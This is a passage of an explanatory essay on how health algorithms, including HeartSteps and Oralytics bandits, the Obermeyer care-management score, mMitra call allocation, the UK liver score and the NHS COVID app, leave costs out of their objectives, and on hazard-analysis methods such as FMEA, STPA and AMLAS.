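The pilot is more informative about burden. One participant's response to suggestions began to fall around 10 July, but the algorithm did not start sending fewer until 16 July. For another participant, the estimated benefit had dropped below zero, but the app still sent suggestions with a probability of 20 to 40 per cent. Liao and colleagues concluded that this was probably too often and began revising the algorithm.

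An app could respond to burden faster by measuring it directly, but the questions would also interrupt users. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) treats measurement as an action that can reduce engagement, and tests this idea on 42 simulated HeartSteps users. Measuring every time worked best when it did no harm. If measuring did a little harm, an algorithm that never measured did best overall, although one that learned when to measure was narrowing the gap by the end. An adjustment for burden may also need retesting in each new study. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that the participants, technology and messages have all changed across the four deployments of HeartSteps.

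### The cost of a prompt in Oralytics

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, works with an electric toothbrush that records each session. An hour before a person usually brushes in the morning and evening, a bandit algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. HeartSteps estimates the future loss from data, whereas Oralytics has a fixed penalty built into the reward:

R = Q − C

Q is the quality of the next brushing session and C is the cost of sending a prompt. Quality is

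Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P is the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. The limit of 180 stops the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long.

If the app sends no prompt, C is zero. If it sends one,

C = ξ₁I₁ + ξ₂I₂

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are weights in seconds of brushing. I₁ is 1 if the person has been brushing well (an average quality above 111) and has received prompts before more than half of recent sessions, and 0 otherwise. I₂ is 1 if the person has received prompts before more than 80 per cent of recent sessions, however well they brush. Both averages cover the past 14 sessions and give more weight to the latest. With both weights at 100, the values Trella and colleagues planned to use, the cost of a prompt is as follows.

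| Recent sessions with a prompt | Average quality 111 or less | Average quality above 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50–80% | 0 | 100 |
| Above 80% | 100 | 200 |

The lower limit for good brushers reflects a belief that prompts annoy them sooner. The 111-second limit is the median brushing time in an earlier study, with sessions over 120 seconds counted as 120.

A penalty of this kind would solve the problem in the invented walking example. A prompt sent the day after another adds at most 9 minutes, so a penalty of more than 9 minutes for prompts on consecutive days would make the bandit prompt every second day. The bandit would still consider one decision at a time, but its reward would reflect enough of each prompt's effect on later days.

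To choose the weights, Trella and colleagues simulated studies of 72 users based on the brushing records of 13 real people. Those people had received no messages, so the researchers had to assume how much a prompt would help. They also assumed that too many prompts would reduce its effect to 80 per cent, 50 per cent or nothing, and that users could recover after a week with fewer prompts. They tried many pairs of weights and compared brushing quality for the average user and for the user at the 25th percentile.

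Setting both weights to zero gave the worst result in every case. Larger weights worked better when users tired more severely. The researchers planned to set each weight to 100 as a compromise between the cases, and to reconsider that value as they gathered more data.

However, the simulation was almost certain to favour a penalty above zero, because simulated users tired under exactly the conditions that the reward penalises, with the same limits of 111 seconds, 50 per cent and 80 per cent. The result shows that the penalty helps if people tire in this way. A trial is needed to establish whether they do, and at what point.

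### Trial results so far

The first Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and included 79 participants from Los Angeles dental clinics, for 70 days each. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 72 whose data the system saved correctly. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) states that everyone in the trial had the app, so the trial cannot show how they would have brushed without it. But chance partly determined who got a prompt and when, so researchers can estimate the effect of individual prompts.

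In the 2024 analysis, researchers tested whether the algorithm had learned anything real. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with participants for whom a prompt made no difference in that situation, then checked whether the real trial's estimates stood out from the simulated ones. Prompts appeared to help in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. They appeared not to help in the morning for people who had brushed fairly well, received more prompts and opened the app. In a third situation, an apparent benefit was probably due to chance.

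This pattern is consistent with burden but does not establish it, because the first two situations differ in time of day, brushing and app use as well as in recent prompts. The simulation also assumed that a prompt can never make the next brushing session worse. The researchers considered such an effect nonsensical, although an irritated user might well skip a session. The paper does not include the trial's planned main analysis.

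The trial also exposed a practical weakness in the app, which downloaded a new schedule of prompts only when the participant opened it. Someone who had stopped opening the app continued to receive prompts from the last schedule, which could cover the rest of the 70 days. That schedule took account of the number of prompts already planned, but not of how the person had brushed since it was downloaded. This design kept the trial running when servers failed, but made it slow to react to the people most likely to be tired of the app. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a safeguard against excessive prompting, an alarm that emails the engineers if the algorithm selects more than a set maximum of prompts for anyone.

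A second, randomised trial should give better evidence of whether the app works. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 participants and a trial period of January 2026 to September 2027. All participants use the toothbrush and an app that records brushing, but only one group receives coaching. According to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, the main outcome is the change in brushing over 19 weeks. That is nearly twice the length of the first trial, so users have more time to tire of the coaching. But comparing coaching with no coaching cannot isolate the effect of the algorithm's penalty for burden. That would require a third group, coached by an algorithm without the penalty.

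### Who pays for learning?

When an algorithm tries a prompt whose effect is uncertain, the recipient bears the consequences if it fails, while everyone the algorithm later serves can benefit from what it learned. Overdorf and colleagues list this transfer of risk as an externality. How much the recipient benefits in return depends on the design.

The 2019 version of HeartSteps learned separately for each person, so most of what it learned from a user helped that same user. Oralytics used one model for all participants and updated it every Sunday. About five people joined every two weeks, so the first participants received prompts based largely on the designers' prior estimates, while those who joined months later benefited from earlier participants' responses.

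HeartSteps also experimented for the sake of research. The algorithm had to send a suggestion at least 10 per cent of the time and withhold one at least 20 per cent of the time, whatever its estimates favoured. These limits let it keep learning if a person changed, and let researchers analyse the data afterwards. Over 90 days with five decisions a day, a person for whom suggestions were useless would still receive about 45 of them, if the app could reach them every time. The harm from each suggestion is small, but a 10 per cent minimum would be much harder to defend for a drug dose.

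Experiments can exclude choices that are known to be dangerous. HeartSteps sends no message if its sensors indicate that the person may be driving, so the experiment never tests sending one at those times.

### When other users make the messages worse

Raghavan, Slivkins, Wortman Vaughan and Wu showed in 2018 that one group of users can impose an externality on another: its presence can worsen the other group's outcomes under the same learning algorithm, even though more users provide more data.

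An invented example shows one way this can happen. An app can send either a general reminder, which works equally well for everyone, or a message written for people on night shifts. The designers guess that the general reminder adds 4 minutes of walking and the night-shift message adds 5. The true figures are 6 and 9. The algorithm always sends the message with the higher current estimate.

| | Night workers only | Day workers join first |
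|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the general reminder | 4 (guess) | 6 (learned from day workers) |
| Estimate for the night-shift message | 5 (guess) | 5 (guess) |
| First message to night workers | Night-shift message | General reminder |
| Lasting gain for night workers | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |

When the algorithm serves only night workers, it sends them the night-shift message and learns how well it works. Once it has learned from day workers that the general reminder adds 6 minutes, it does not try the night-shift message, which it estimates would add only 5. Each night worker then loses 3 minutes per prompt, even though all the new data were accurate.

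An algorithm that sometimes tries uncertain messages would probably find the better message for night workers eventually, but later than it would have without the day workers. The designers could speed this up by setting aside some trials for night workers. This smaller group would then bear more experiments per person, since testing a message takes about as many trials in a small group as in a large one.

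A shared model can cause the same harm in a second way. If it has no variable that separates two groups, it fits their average, which mostly reflects the larger group. Trella and colleagues compared a shared model with separate ones in simulations based on the Oralytics data. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with separate models, and the 25th-percentile figures were almost identical. Sharing therefore did not clearly hurt poor brushers as a whole, but a small group spread across the range of brushing quality could still have done worse without affecting either figure.

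### Consent and the case against fixed rules

The participants in these trials knew they had joined a study, and an ethics board at the University of California, Los Angeles, approved the Oralytics consent procedures. An app in ordinary use can keep experimenting for years. A user who accepts "personalised messages" at sign-up may not realise that some of them are tests, or that the results mainly help other people.

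Even well-informed consent covers only part of the problem. A night worker can agree to receive uncertain messages, but she cannot judge how her messages will change when thousands of day workers join. Someone therefore needs to check outcomes by group while the system is running.

Defenders of learning systems reply that fixed rules also expose people to untested choices. Reminding everyone at eight each morning is also a guess, and nobody can find out whether the reminder helps if every user gets it. The first HeartSteps study used a fixed rule and kept sending suggestions at the same rate even as their effect declined. An algorithm that occasionally withholds a prompt can detect such a decline and respond to it.

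As with withheld alerts, the case for experimenting weakens once the evidence favours one choice. After the estimated benefit of suggestions for one HeartSteps pilot participant fell below zero, the main reason to keep sending them was to learn something for the future, and a person can reasonably refuse to take part in that.

An app could let users limit the number of prompts or choose a fixed schedule without losing the rest of the service. This would protect those who mind interruptions most, but it would also change the data the algorithm learns from. If the people who tire of prompts fastest choose the fixed schedule, the remaining data come from people who tolerate prompts well, and the algorithm will underestimate the burden on new users.

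## Programmes that choose whom to help

A nurse can reach only so many people in a week, unlike a messaging app. Programmes that offer such limited help often use software to score everyone who might need it, then serve the people at the top of the list until the places run out.

A wrong inclusion costs more under a fixed budget than it would otherwise. Let b be the benefit to a person who gets a place, and v the benefit that the first person left out would have had. Giving the place to the first person changes the total benefit by

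b − v

In an invented example, an enrolled patient gains 2 days of healthy life, and the person just below the cut-off would have gained 6. Enrolling the first instead of the second loses 4 days, but an evaluation that follows only enrolled patients will record a gain of 2. The person left out can be worse off than a patient whose scan moves down a queue, because she may never be enrolled.

### Spending in place of illness

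The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the hospital's programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

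The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need. The program used predicted spending as a proxy for need. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, without using race.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
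| Next year's costs, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Next year's costs, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy would have revealed little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to problems with transport, jobs and child care, which can keep poorer patients from appointments even with insurance, and to distrust and bias between patients and doctors. A Black patient with $5,000 of costs is on average sicker than a White patient with the same costs, according to Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers.

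To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 would have gone to different people. No real programme could achieve this, because the swaps relied on patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance. The researchers also swapped in only one direction, replacing White patients with Black patients.

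A fairer test is to train new programs to predict different outcomes, known as labels. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three such programs with the same data and method, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients each ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
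| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for about 40 per cent more illness and about a quarter less spending.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 per cent if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been picked.

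### The financial aim behind the label

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier abstract about the same program, traces the bias to the program's objective, not to its data or prediction method. Hospitals and insurers pay for care, so accurate cost forecasts serve their purpose, but society also values health. The abstract therefore treats the bias as a sign of a wider problem, "externalities produced when health care providers focus too narrowly on financial motives".

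The results with different labels only partly support this argument. Care management does not reduce costs overall, according to Obermeyer and colleagues. It works mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency care. An insurer that cared only about money should therefore have ranked patients by avoidable costs, which would have raised the Black share from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent, more than half the way to the 26.7 per cent that the health label gave. On these figures, much of the harm came from a label that served even the insurer's own purposes poorly. The rest fits the externality argument better, because it concerns improvements in health that would save the insurer nothing.

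The program's maker repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A label that combined health with costs reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This test used past data, so the 84 per cent does not describe a change in who got care. In 2019 the researchers were still working with the maker, without pay, to put better labels into a later version.

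Other programs have been withdrawn instead of repaired. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against, 24 of which their owners had abandoned. One, in Arkansas, cut the hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Nobody in the state could explain to one recipient why her hours had fallen. The state abandoned the program three years later, after a court ruled it invalid. The people it harmed could see what they had lost because they already had the care, whereas patients whom the spending score ranked too low had never had a care-management nurse and so had no cut to complain about.

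### Calls to mothers in India

A programme can also rank people by how much difference its help would make. mMitra, run by the Indian non-profit ARMMAN, sends recorded health messages to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that about 90 per cent of these women live below the international poverty line and that 22 per cent drop out within three months. Health workers telephone some women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far more women than they can call.

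ARMMAN uses a restless multi-armed bandit to choose whom to call. This is a model of many people whose engagement changes whether or not anyone calls them. A woman is engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The objective is the weekly number of engaged women, summed over time, with later weeks weighted slightly less.

Let g be the rise in a woman's chance of engaging next week if someone calls her, s her chance of staying engaged from one week to the next, and r her chance of returning without a call. The effect of the call shrinks by a factor of s − r each week. If we ignore later calls and the discount, one call therefore adds

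g / (1 − (s − r))

weeks of listening. The table applies this to three invented women, none of whom is listening now.

| | Returns without a call (r) | Returns with a call (r + g) | Stays engaged (s) | Weeks gained per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 10% | 50% | 80% | 1.33 |
| Woman B | 5% | 15% | 60% | 0.22 |
| Woman C | 60% | 90% | 80% | 0.38 |

Woman C would probably return without help, so calling woman A achieves more. Woman B is the least likely to return but still has the lowest priority, because a call seldom changes what she does.

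The real system ranks women by a related figure, the Whittle index, which also takes account of later calls. If the planner earned a bonus for not calling a woman, her index would be the smallest bonus that made not calling her as good as calling her. Each week, the women with the highest indices get the calls.

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) tested the system on 23,003 women, randomly assigned to three groups for seven weeks. All three groups received the recorded messages. In one group health workers also called the women whom the bandit chose, in another they called women in order of enrolment, and in the third they made no calls. The study counted lost weeks of listening by adding up, over the seven weeks, how many fewer women were engaged each week than at the start.

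| | Bandit | Order of enrolment | No extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7,668 | 7,668 | 7,667 |
| Calls per week (average) | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| Lost weeks prevented | 622 | 101 | – |
| Reduction in lost weeks | 32.0% | 5.2% | – |
| P value, compared with no extra calls | 0.044 | 0.740 | – |

Calls chosen by the bandit gained about one week of listening for every two or three calls, compared with one week for every 16 calls made in order of enrolment. The P value for this difference was 0.098, so the evidence that the bandit did better is weaker than the size of the gap suggests.

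*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes two follow-up studies from 2022, with 44,000 and 15,000 women, in which the bandit's calls did not prevent a significant number of lost weeks. In the second study, the system predicted women's behaviour more accurately than in 2021, but its calls achieved less. Average accuracy across all the women is a poor guide to whether a ranking puts the right people at the top.

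The researchers also trained the prediction model directly to maximise the listening that its choices would produce, as estimated from past records. In a trial of 9,000 women, this version reduced lost weeks by 31 per cent compared with no calls, while the older version reduced them by 10 per cent. Together with the two studies from 2022, the 10 per cent result suggests that the older version's 32 per cent reduction in its first test was partly luck.

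### From listening to health

Because a woman can listen to every message and still not take her iron tablets, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the calls affected health knowledge and behaviour. The researchers randomly split 34,453 women into two halves, and the bandit selected 4,495 women in each. Health workers called the selected women in only one half, at most once each. Interviewers later surveyed selected women from both halves who had given birth after the calls, without knowing which half each woman was in. These are the three most favourable results among the women who had enrolled in the first two of the three months.

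| Survey score | Not called | Called | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues present all three as significant improvements, but the iron result does not meet the usual 5 per cent standard. The survey had more than 20 questions, so at least one result would be expected to meet that standard by chance. There was no clear difference among women who enrolled in the third month. The researchers think this is because these women already listened more.

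The birth-weight result is weak evidence of better knowledge. Almost every mother in both groups said she knew the weight, but only answers of 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more were accepted, so a mother who correctly remembered a lower weight would apparently have scored nothing. The difference between the groups may reflect heavier babies or chance.

The survey also included only women who had answered the health worker's call in the called group, about 77 per cent of those selected, while it could include any selected woman in the comparison group. Women who answer calls may also be more likely to take supplements, and the researchers' matching by Whittle index does not remove this difference. The calls may have improved some habits, but the trial did not measure outcomes such as anaemia, and the bandit's objective is still based only on listening.

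### The women who get no call

In the 2021 study, four-fifths of the women in the bandit group got no call from a health worker. Many would have kept listening anyway, but others were probably like woman B. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, explain that a Whittle index does not guarantee anyone a turn and tends to give all the help to a small group. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports tests in which almost half of the people never got any help. Someone who is passed over can drift into a state where help makes little difference, which keeps her rank low.

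ARMMAN's rule of one call per woman stops the same few from getting all the calls. But before the ranking starts, another rule excludes any woman who has not answered a message in the previous four weeks, because her number may no longer work. In the trial, this left 19,970 of 34,453 women, so more than 14,000 had no chance of a call. Some had presumably changed their number, but others may have had a problem that a health worker could have solved, such as messages arriving when someone else had the phone.

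The system also collects the least data on the women it passes over. More than 80 per cent of the women in the studies that Verma and colleagues analysed never got a call, so the researchers had to estimate their response from that of women with similar listening habits. If the estimate for a group is too low, its members get few calls, so the error can persist.

Herlihy and colleagues propose giving every person a minimum chance of help each week and setting individual chances above that minimum to maximise total benefit. With 225 calls a week for 7,668 women, the average chance is 2.9 per cent. A minimum of 1 per cent would take up about 77 calls, and over 40 weeks each woman would have at least a one in three chance of a call. If those 77 calls worked only as well as calls made in order of enrolment did in 2021, the programme would prevent a little over a quarter fewer of the lost weeks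 than it does now. The actual reduction in benefit would be smaller, because some of the guaranteed calls would go to women whom the index would have chosen anyway.

### Liver transplants and the five-year limit

The UK liver score also ranks people by predicted benefit, M2 − M1, but counts only the first five years. Attia and co-authors modelled its effect in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024, using the records of 1,808 patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed. Younger and older patients had about equally severe liver disease but very different scores.

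| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant (M1) | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant (M2) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

M2 is capped at five years (1,826 days), and both groups are close to that maximum, so it differs little between them. The ranking then depends almost entirely on M1. The patient who would die sooner without a liver goes first, so the score largely measures urgency instead of the benefit it was meant to measure.

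A longer horizon would change the order, though it might have to be much longer. If a patient's death rate h is constant, their expected survival within T years is (1 − e^(−hT))/h. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a younger patient's death rate is 0.3 a year without a transplant and 0.03 with one, and an older patient's rates are 0.8 and 0.06.

| Years counted | Gain for the younger patient | Gain for the older patient |
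|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 | 5.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 20 | 11.7 years | 10.4 years |

Here the younger patient ranks above the older one only if the score counts more than about 14 years. Extending the limit to ten years would narrow the gap but not reverse it, and would require survival forecasts based on less data.

The score also has a reasonable defence that would still apply if its horizon were longer. A younger patient passed over today is more likely to be alive when the next liver arrives, so she may only have to wait longer, whereas an older patient may lose his only chance. This defence fails if she is passed over repeatedly while her health declines. NHSBT replied to critics by counting the young people who had received livers, and in 2022 it revised the score for cancer patients, but neither response addressed what happens after the fifth year.

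### The contact app in England and Wales

The NHS COVID-19 app, launched in September 2020, asked people to accept a burden mainly for the benefit of others. It used Bluetooth signals to estimate how close two phones had been and for how long. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app advised people whose estimated exposure was above a threshold to stay at home.

Wymant and co-authors assessed the app's first three months in *Nature* in 2021. About 16.5 million people used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million notifications. About 6 per cent of the people notified later developed symptoms and tested positive. The researchers estimated that the app averted 284,000 infections using a model based on the notifications, and 594,000 by comparing neighbouring areas with different levels of use. The second figure could be too high if people in areas with more users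 were also more careful in other ways.

The app therefore sent between three and six notifications for each infection it averted. If each notification led to seven days at home (an assumed figure), people spent between 20 and 42 days in isolation per infection averted. The true number was probably lower, because the advice was not legally binding and many people did not follow it fully.

People who did not have the virus spent most of those days in isolation, and this also burdened others. A parent who stayed in one room left the child care to someone else, an employer lost a worker, and a hospital lost a nurse whose patients then had less care. The app protected users' privacy by not recording their jobs or households, so its threshold applied the same implied weight to everyone, whether they were a nurse in a short-staffed ward or someone who worked at home.

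By July 2021 that weight was harder to justify. Infections were rising fast, and the app sent nearly 690,000 notifications in one week. Vaccination had also made each averted infection less likely to prevent a death, while a day of isolation was as burdensome as before. On 19 July the government let fully vaccinated health workers in England return to work in exceptional circumstances even if they were contacts.

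On 2 August the app's rule changed for people who tested positive without symptoms. The app now notified their contacts from the two days before the test, instead of the previous five. Contacts from the earlier days were less likely to have caught the virus, so the change removed many days of isolation for a relatively small loss of protection. It applied regardless of who the contacts were. From 16 August, England stopped requiring fully vaccinated contacts to isolate at all.

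### How each programme left costs out

The four programmes differ in the main way that a cost dropped out of the objective.

| Programme | Main way the cost dropped out | What the objective missed |
|---|---|---|
| Care management | Unrecorded | Illness that had not led to spending |
| Calls to mothers | Unrecorded | Health, as distinct from listening |
| Liver transplants | After the time horizon | Years of life beyond the fifth |
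| Contact app | People outside the data | Households, employers and hospital patients |

The remaining way, treating patients as independent, is not the main fault in any of them. The app was meant to stop one person infecting another, so links between people were central to its design. The bandit includes one link, the limit on calls, but otherwise treats each woman separately. If a woman tells a pregnant neighbour what she has heard, the objective does not count it.

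The remedies also differ. A hospital can use records it already has to replace spending as the label with a better measure, and a survey can show whether listening leads to healthier habits. The liver score needs longer follow-up and a decision about how much later years should count. The app's designers would have had to collect information about jobs and households, with some loss of privacy, or rely on exemptions outside the software, as the government did for health workers.

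## Finding omitted costs by hazard analysis

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the care-management score only after hospitals had used it on patients. A hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm in use, can begin while the system is still being designed. It needs no patients and little data, but it finds only the harms that its team thinks to look for. Engineers developed the standard methods for aircraft, chemical plants and other dangerous machinery, so a hospital that wants to find harm to other patients has to add its own questions.

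### A procedure to follow before launch

A team can search for omitted costs in five steps:

1. Draw the care pathway, from the first measurement to the patient's recovery at home, and mark where the software's output enters it.
2. List everyone whose time, treatment or risk could change, including people who never appear in the software's data.
3. At each step of the pathway, ask what happens if the output is wrong, late, ignored, or right but acted on for everyone.
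4. Trace each effect to the person who bears it.
5. Write a requirement for the effect if the team can name an acceptable limit, and a measurement if it cannot.

The table applies the last three steps to a sepsis alert on a ward.

| The alert is | Effect | Who bears it | Requirement or measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A nurse examines a patient who does not have sepsis | The nurse's other patients | Measure review time per shift |
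| Late | A doctor who has already ordered antibiotics stops to read the alert | The doctor's other patients | The alert must stay silent once treatment has begun |
| Ignored | Staff get used to dismissing alerts | Patients flagged by other alerts | Measure response times to existing alerts before and after launch |
| Right but acted on for everyone | More patients go to intensive care early | People waiting for a bed | Measure total hours in intensive care and waiting times |

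The last row is the easiest to overlook because nothing has gone wrong. In a hypothetical case, four patients a day are correctly transferred 12 hours earlier than before but discharged no earlier. They take up 48 extra bed-hours a day, which is equivalent to two beds.

Tracing an effect means following it until someone loses something specific. For example, the team should continue from "the nurse is busier" to "a patient recovering from surgery gets pain relief 20 minutes late", because it can then ask how often this would happen and how much it matters. The team should also ask the same questions about current practice, since a delay that patients would face with or without the software does not help anyone choose between the two.

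The list will be long, so the team needs a rough way to rank the effects. It can multiply how often each effect occurs by the number of people affected and the loss to each, and guesses are good enough at this stage. The team can leave an effect for later if the product is small even with the highest plausible guesses.

### What the established methods look for

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, lists the ways in which each step of a process could fail. The team scores each failure for how often it occurs (O), how severe its effect is (S) and how hard it is to detect (D), usually from 1 to 10, then ranks the failures by the product O × S × D. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives an example of this scoring for a clinical process that includes an AI model. An unreliable model scores 3 × 8 × 10, or 240, while human error in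 interpreting the data scores 3 × 10 × 4, or 120. The model ranks higher mainly because its errors are harder to detect.

In that example, every failure in the steps where clinicians interpret results and choose treatment has the same effect, "patient damage". FMEA would have no row for a correct alert that takes a nurse away from another patient, because no step has failed. The results also depend on who takes part. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, note that the method takes a lot of time and relies heavily on experts' experience. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study in a children's department, suggests that teams from more professions might have produced better assessments.

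Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits externalities better. It looks for harm that arises when parts that each work correctly interact badly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains. The analyst first lists the losses that matter to the people involved and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. For a sepsis alert, a doctor (the controller) orders a blood test (the control action) for a patient, and the result is the feedback. The analyst then asks whether each action could cause harm if someone takes it when they shouldn't, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it for too long. Finally, the analyst works out what could lead to each unsafe action and writes safety requirements to prevent it.

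Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a Dutch sepsis alert for premature babies and a Canadian program that sets insulin doses. They found that an alert's role depends on hospital policy. Doctors control the treatment if they may ignore the alert, but the alert in effect controls the doctors if the hospital requires them to follow it. The paper also adds that retraining or wider use can cause harm by changing what a system does after its safeguards are in place, which STPA does not usually consider.

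Their lists of losses show how a cost can drop out at the first step:

| System | Losses listed |
|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Death or injury of premature babies, lost time, the doctor's reputation, patients' privacy |
| Insulin program | Death or injury of the patient, quality of life, lost efficiency, money |

Lost time appears in the first list as inefficiency, with no separate entry for a baby whose nurse has left to answer another baby's alert. The second list has no entry for a partner the device wakes at night. STPA can cover both cases if the analyst adds these people to the list and the diagram, and connects the shared nurse to both babies.

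Doing so adds work to an already laborious method. For the insulin program, Rismani met monthly with two researchers for eight months. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) states that analysts mainly use STPA for severe losses such as deaths, so small delays spread over many patients may not seem worth the effort. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, found that most studies look only at how a system operates after launch, when someone has already chosen its objective.

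*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers the development of the model itself in six stages: defining the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing data, and training, testing and deploying the model. At each stage, the developers gather evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a cancer-screening model, a requirement might set acceptable rates of true and false positives.

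AMLAS starts from safety requirements that someone else has written for the whole system, and it explicitly assumes they are correct. If nobody has written a requirement about patients in other beds, a team can complete all six stages without considering them. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the requirements AMLAS itself produces always concern the model's performance and robustness. This limits what they can cover, because the harm an alert causes other patients depends on how many nurses are on duty.

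Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for models that learn once from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, with a delivery vehicle as its example. It points out that developers write the reward during the training stage, but the reward also affects which situations the program explores and so what data it gathers. The developers therefore cannot deal with the data and the objective in separate stages.

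Hawkins and colleagues consider crowding only as a source of error. They warn that a model predicting deaths in intensive care is sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand for beds. The analyst also has to ask whether the model's output changes that demand.

### Sudden changes of dose

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, pointed out a hazard in the design of the AI Clinician. The system bases each recommendation only on the patient's current state, so it could recommend a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. Norepinephrine, a vasopressor, acts within minutes. A sharp rise in its dose can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sharp fall can cause blood pressure to collapse.

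Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) looked for this hazard systematically in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They tested a policy adapted from related work on sepsis rather than the published AI Clinician, though both choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They first mapped the care pathway, in which a doctor decides on a dose, sees the software's recommendation, and then makes a final decision, which a nurse carries out. Asking for the doctor's own dose first lets researchers measure how much the software changes it.

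The team then considered what would happen if a vasopressor dose was missing, unnecessary, late or incorrect. They identified six hazards, including a sudden change between two doses. They traced that hazard back through the pathway and found 19 possible causes. Some were physical, such as a kinked tube or a failed pump. Others were human, such as a nurse's arithmetic error or a doctor's habit of trusting the computer. Five were in the software's design, including a reward that was too crude.

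They next checked the records of 2,160 patients for vasopressor doses that changed by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min from one to the next. The software can choose no vasopressor or one of four dose bands, with median doses of 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min. A change above 0.75 therefore means going from no vasopressor to the highest band in one step, or the reverse.

To reduce these jumps, Jia and colleagues told the software about the previous dose and penalized changes above the limit during training. The table also includes the share of time on vasopressors, which comes from an earlier paper on the same patients, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* by Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020).

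| | Patients with a sudden large change | Share of time on vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) | 15% |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) | 38% |
| Modified policy | 170 (8%) | 24% |

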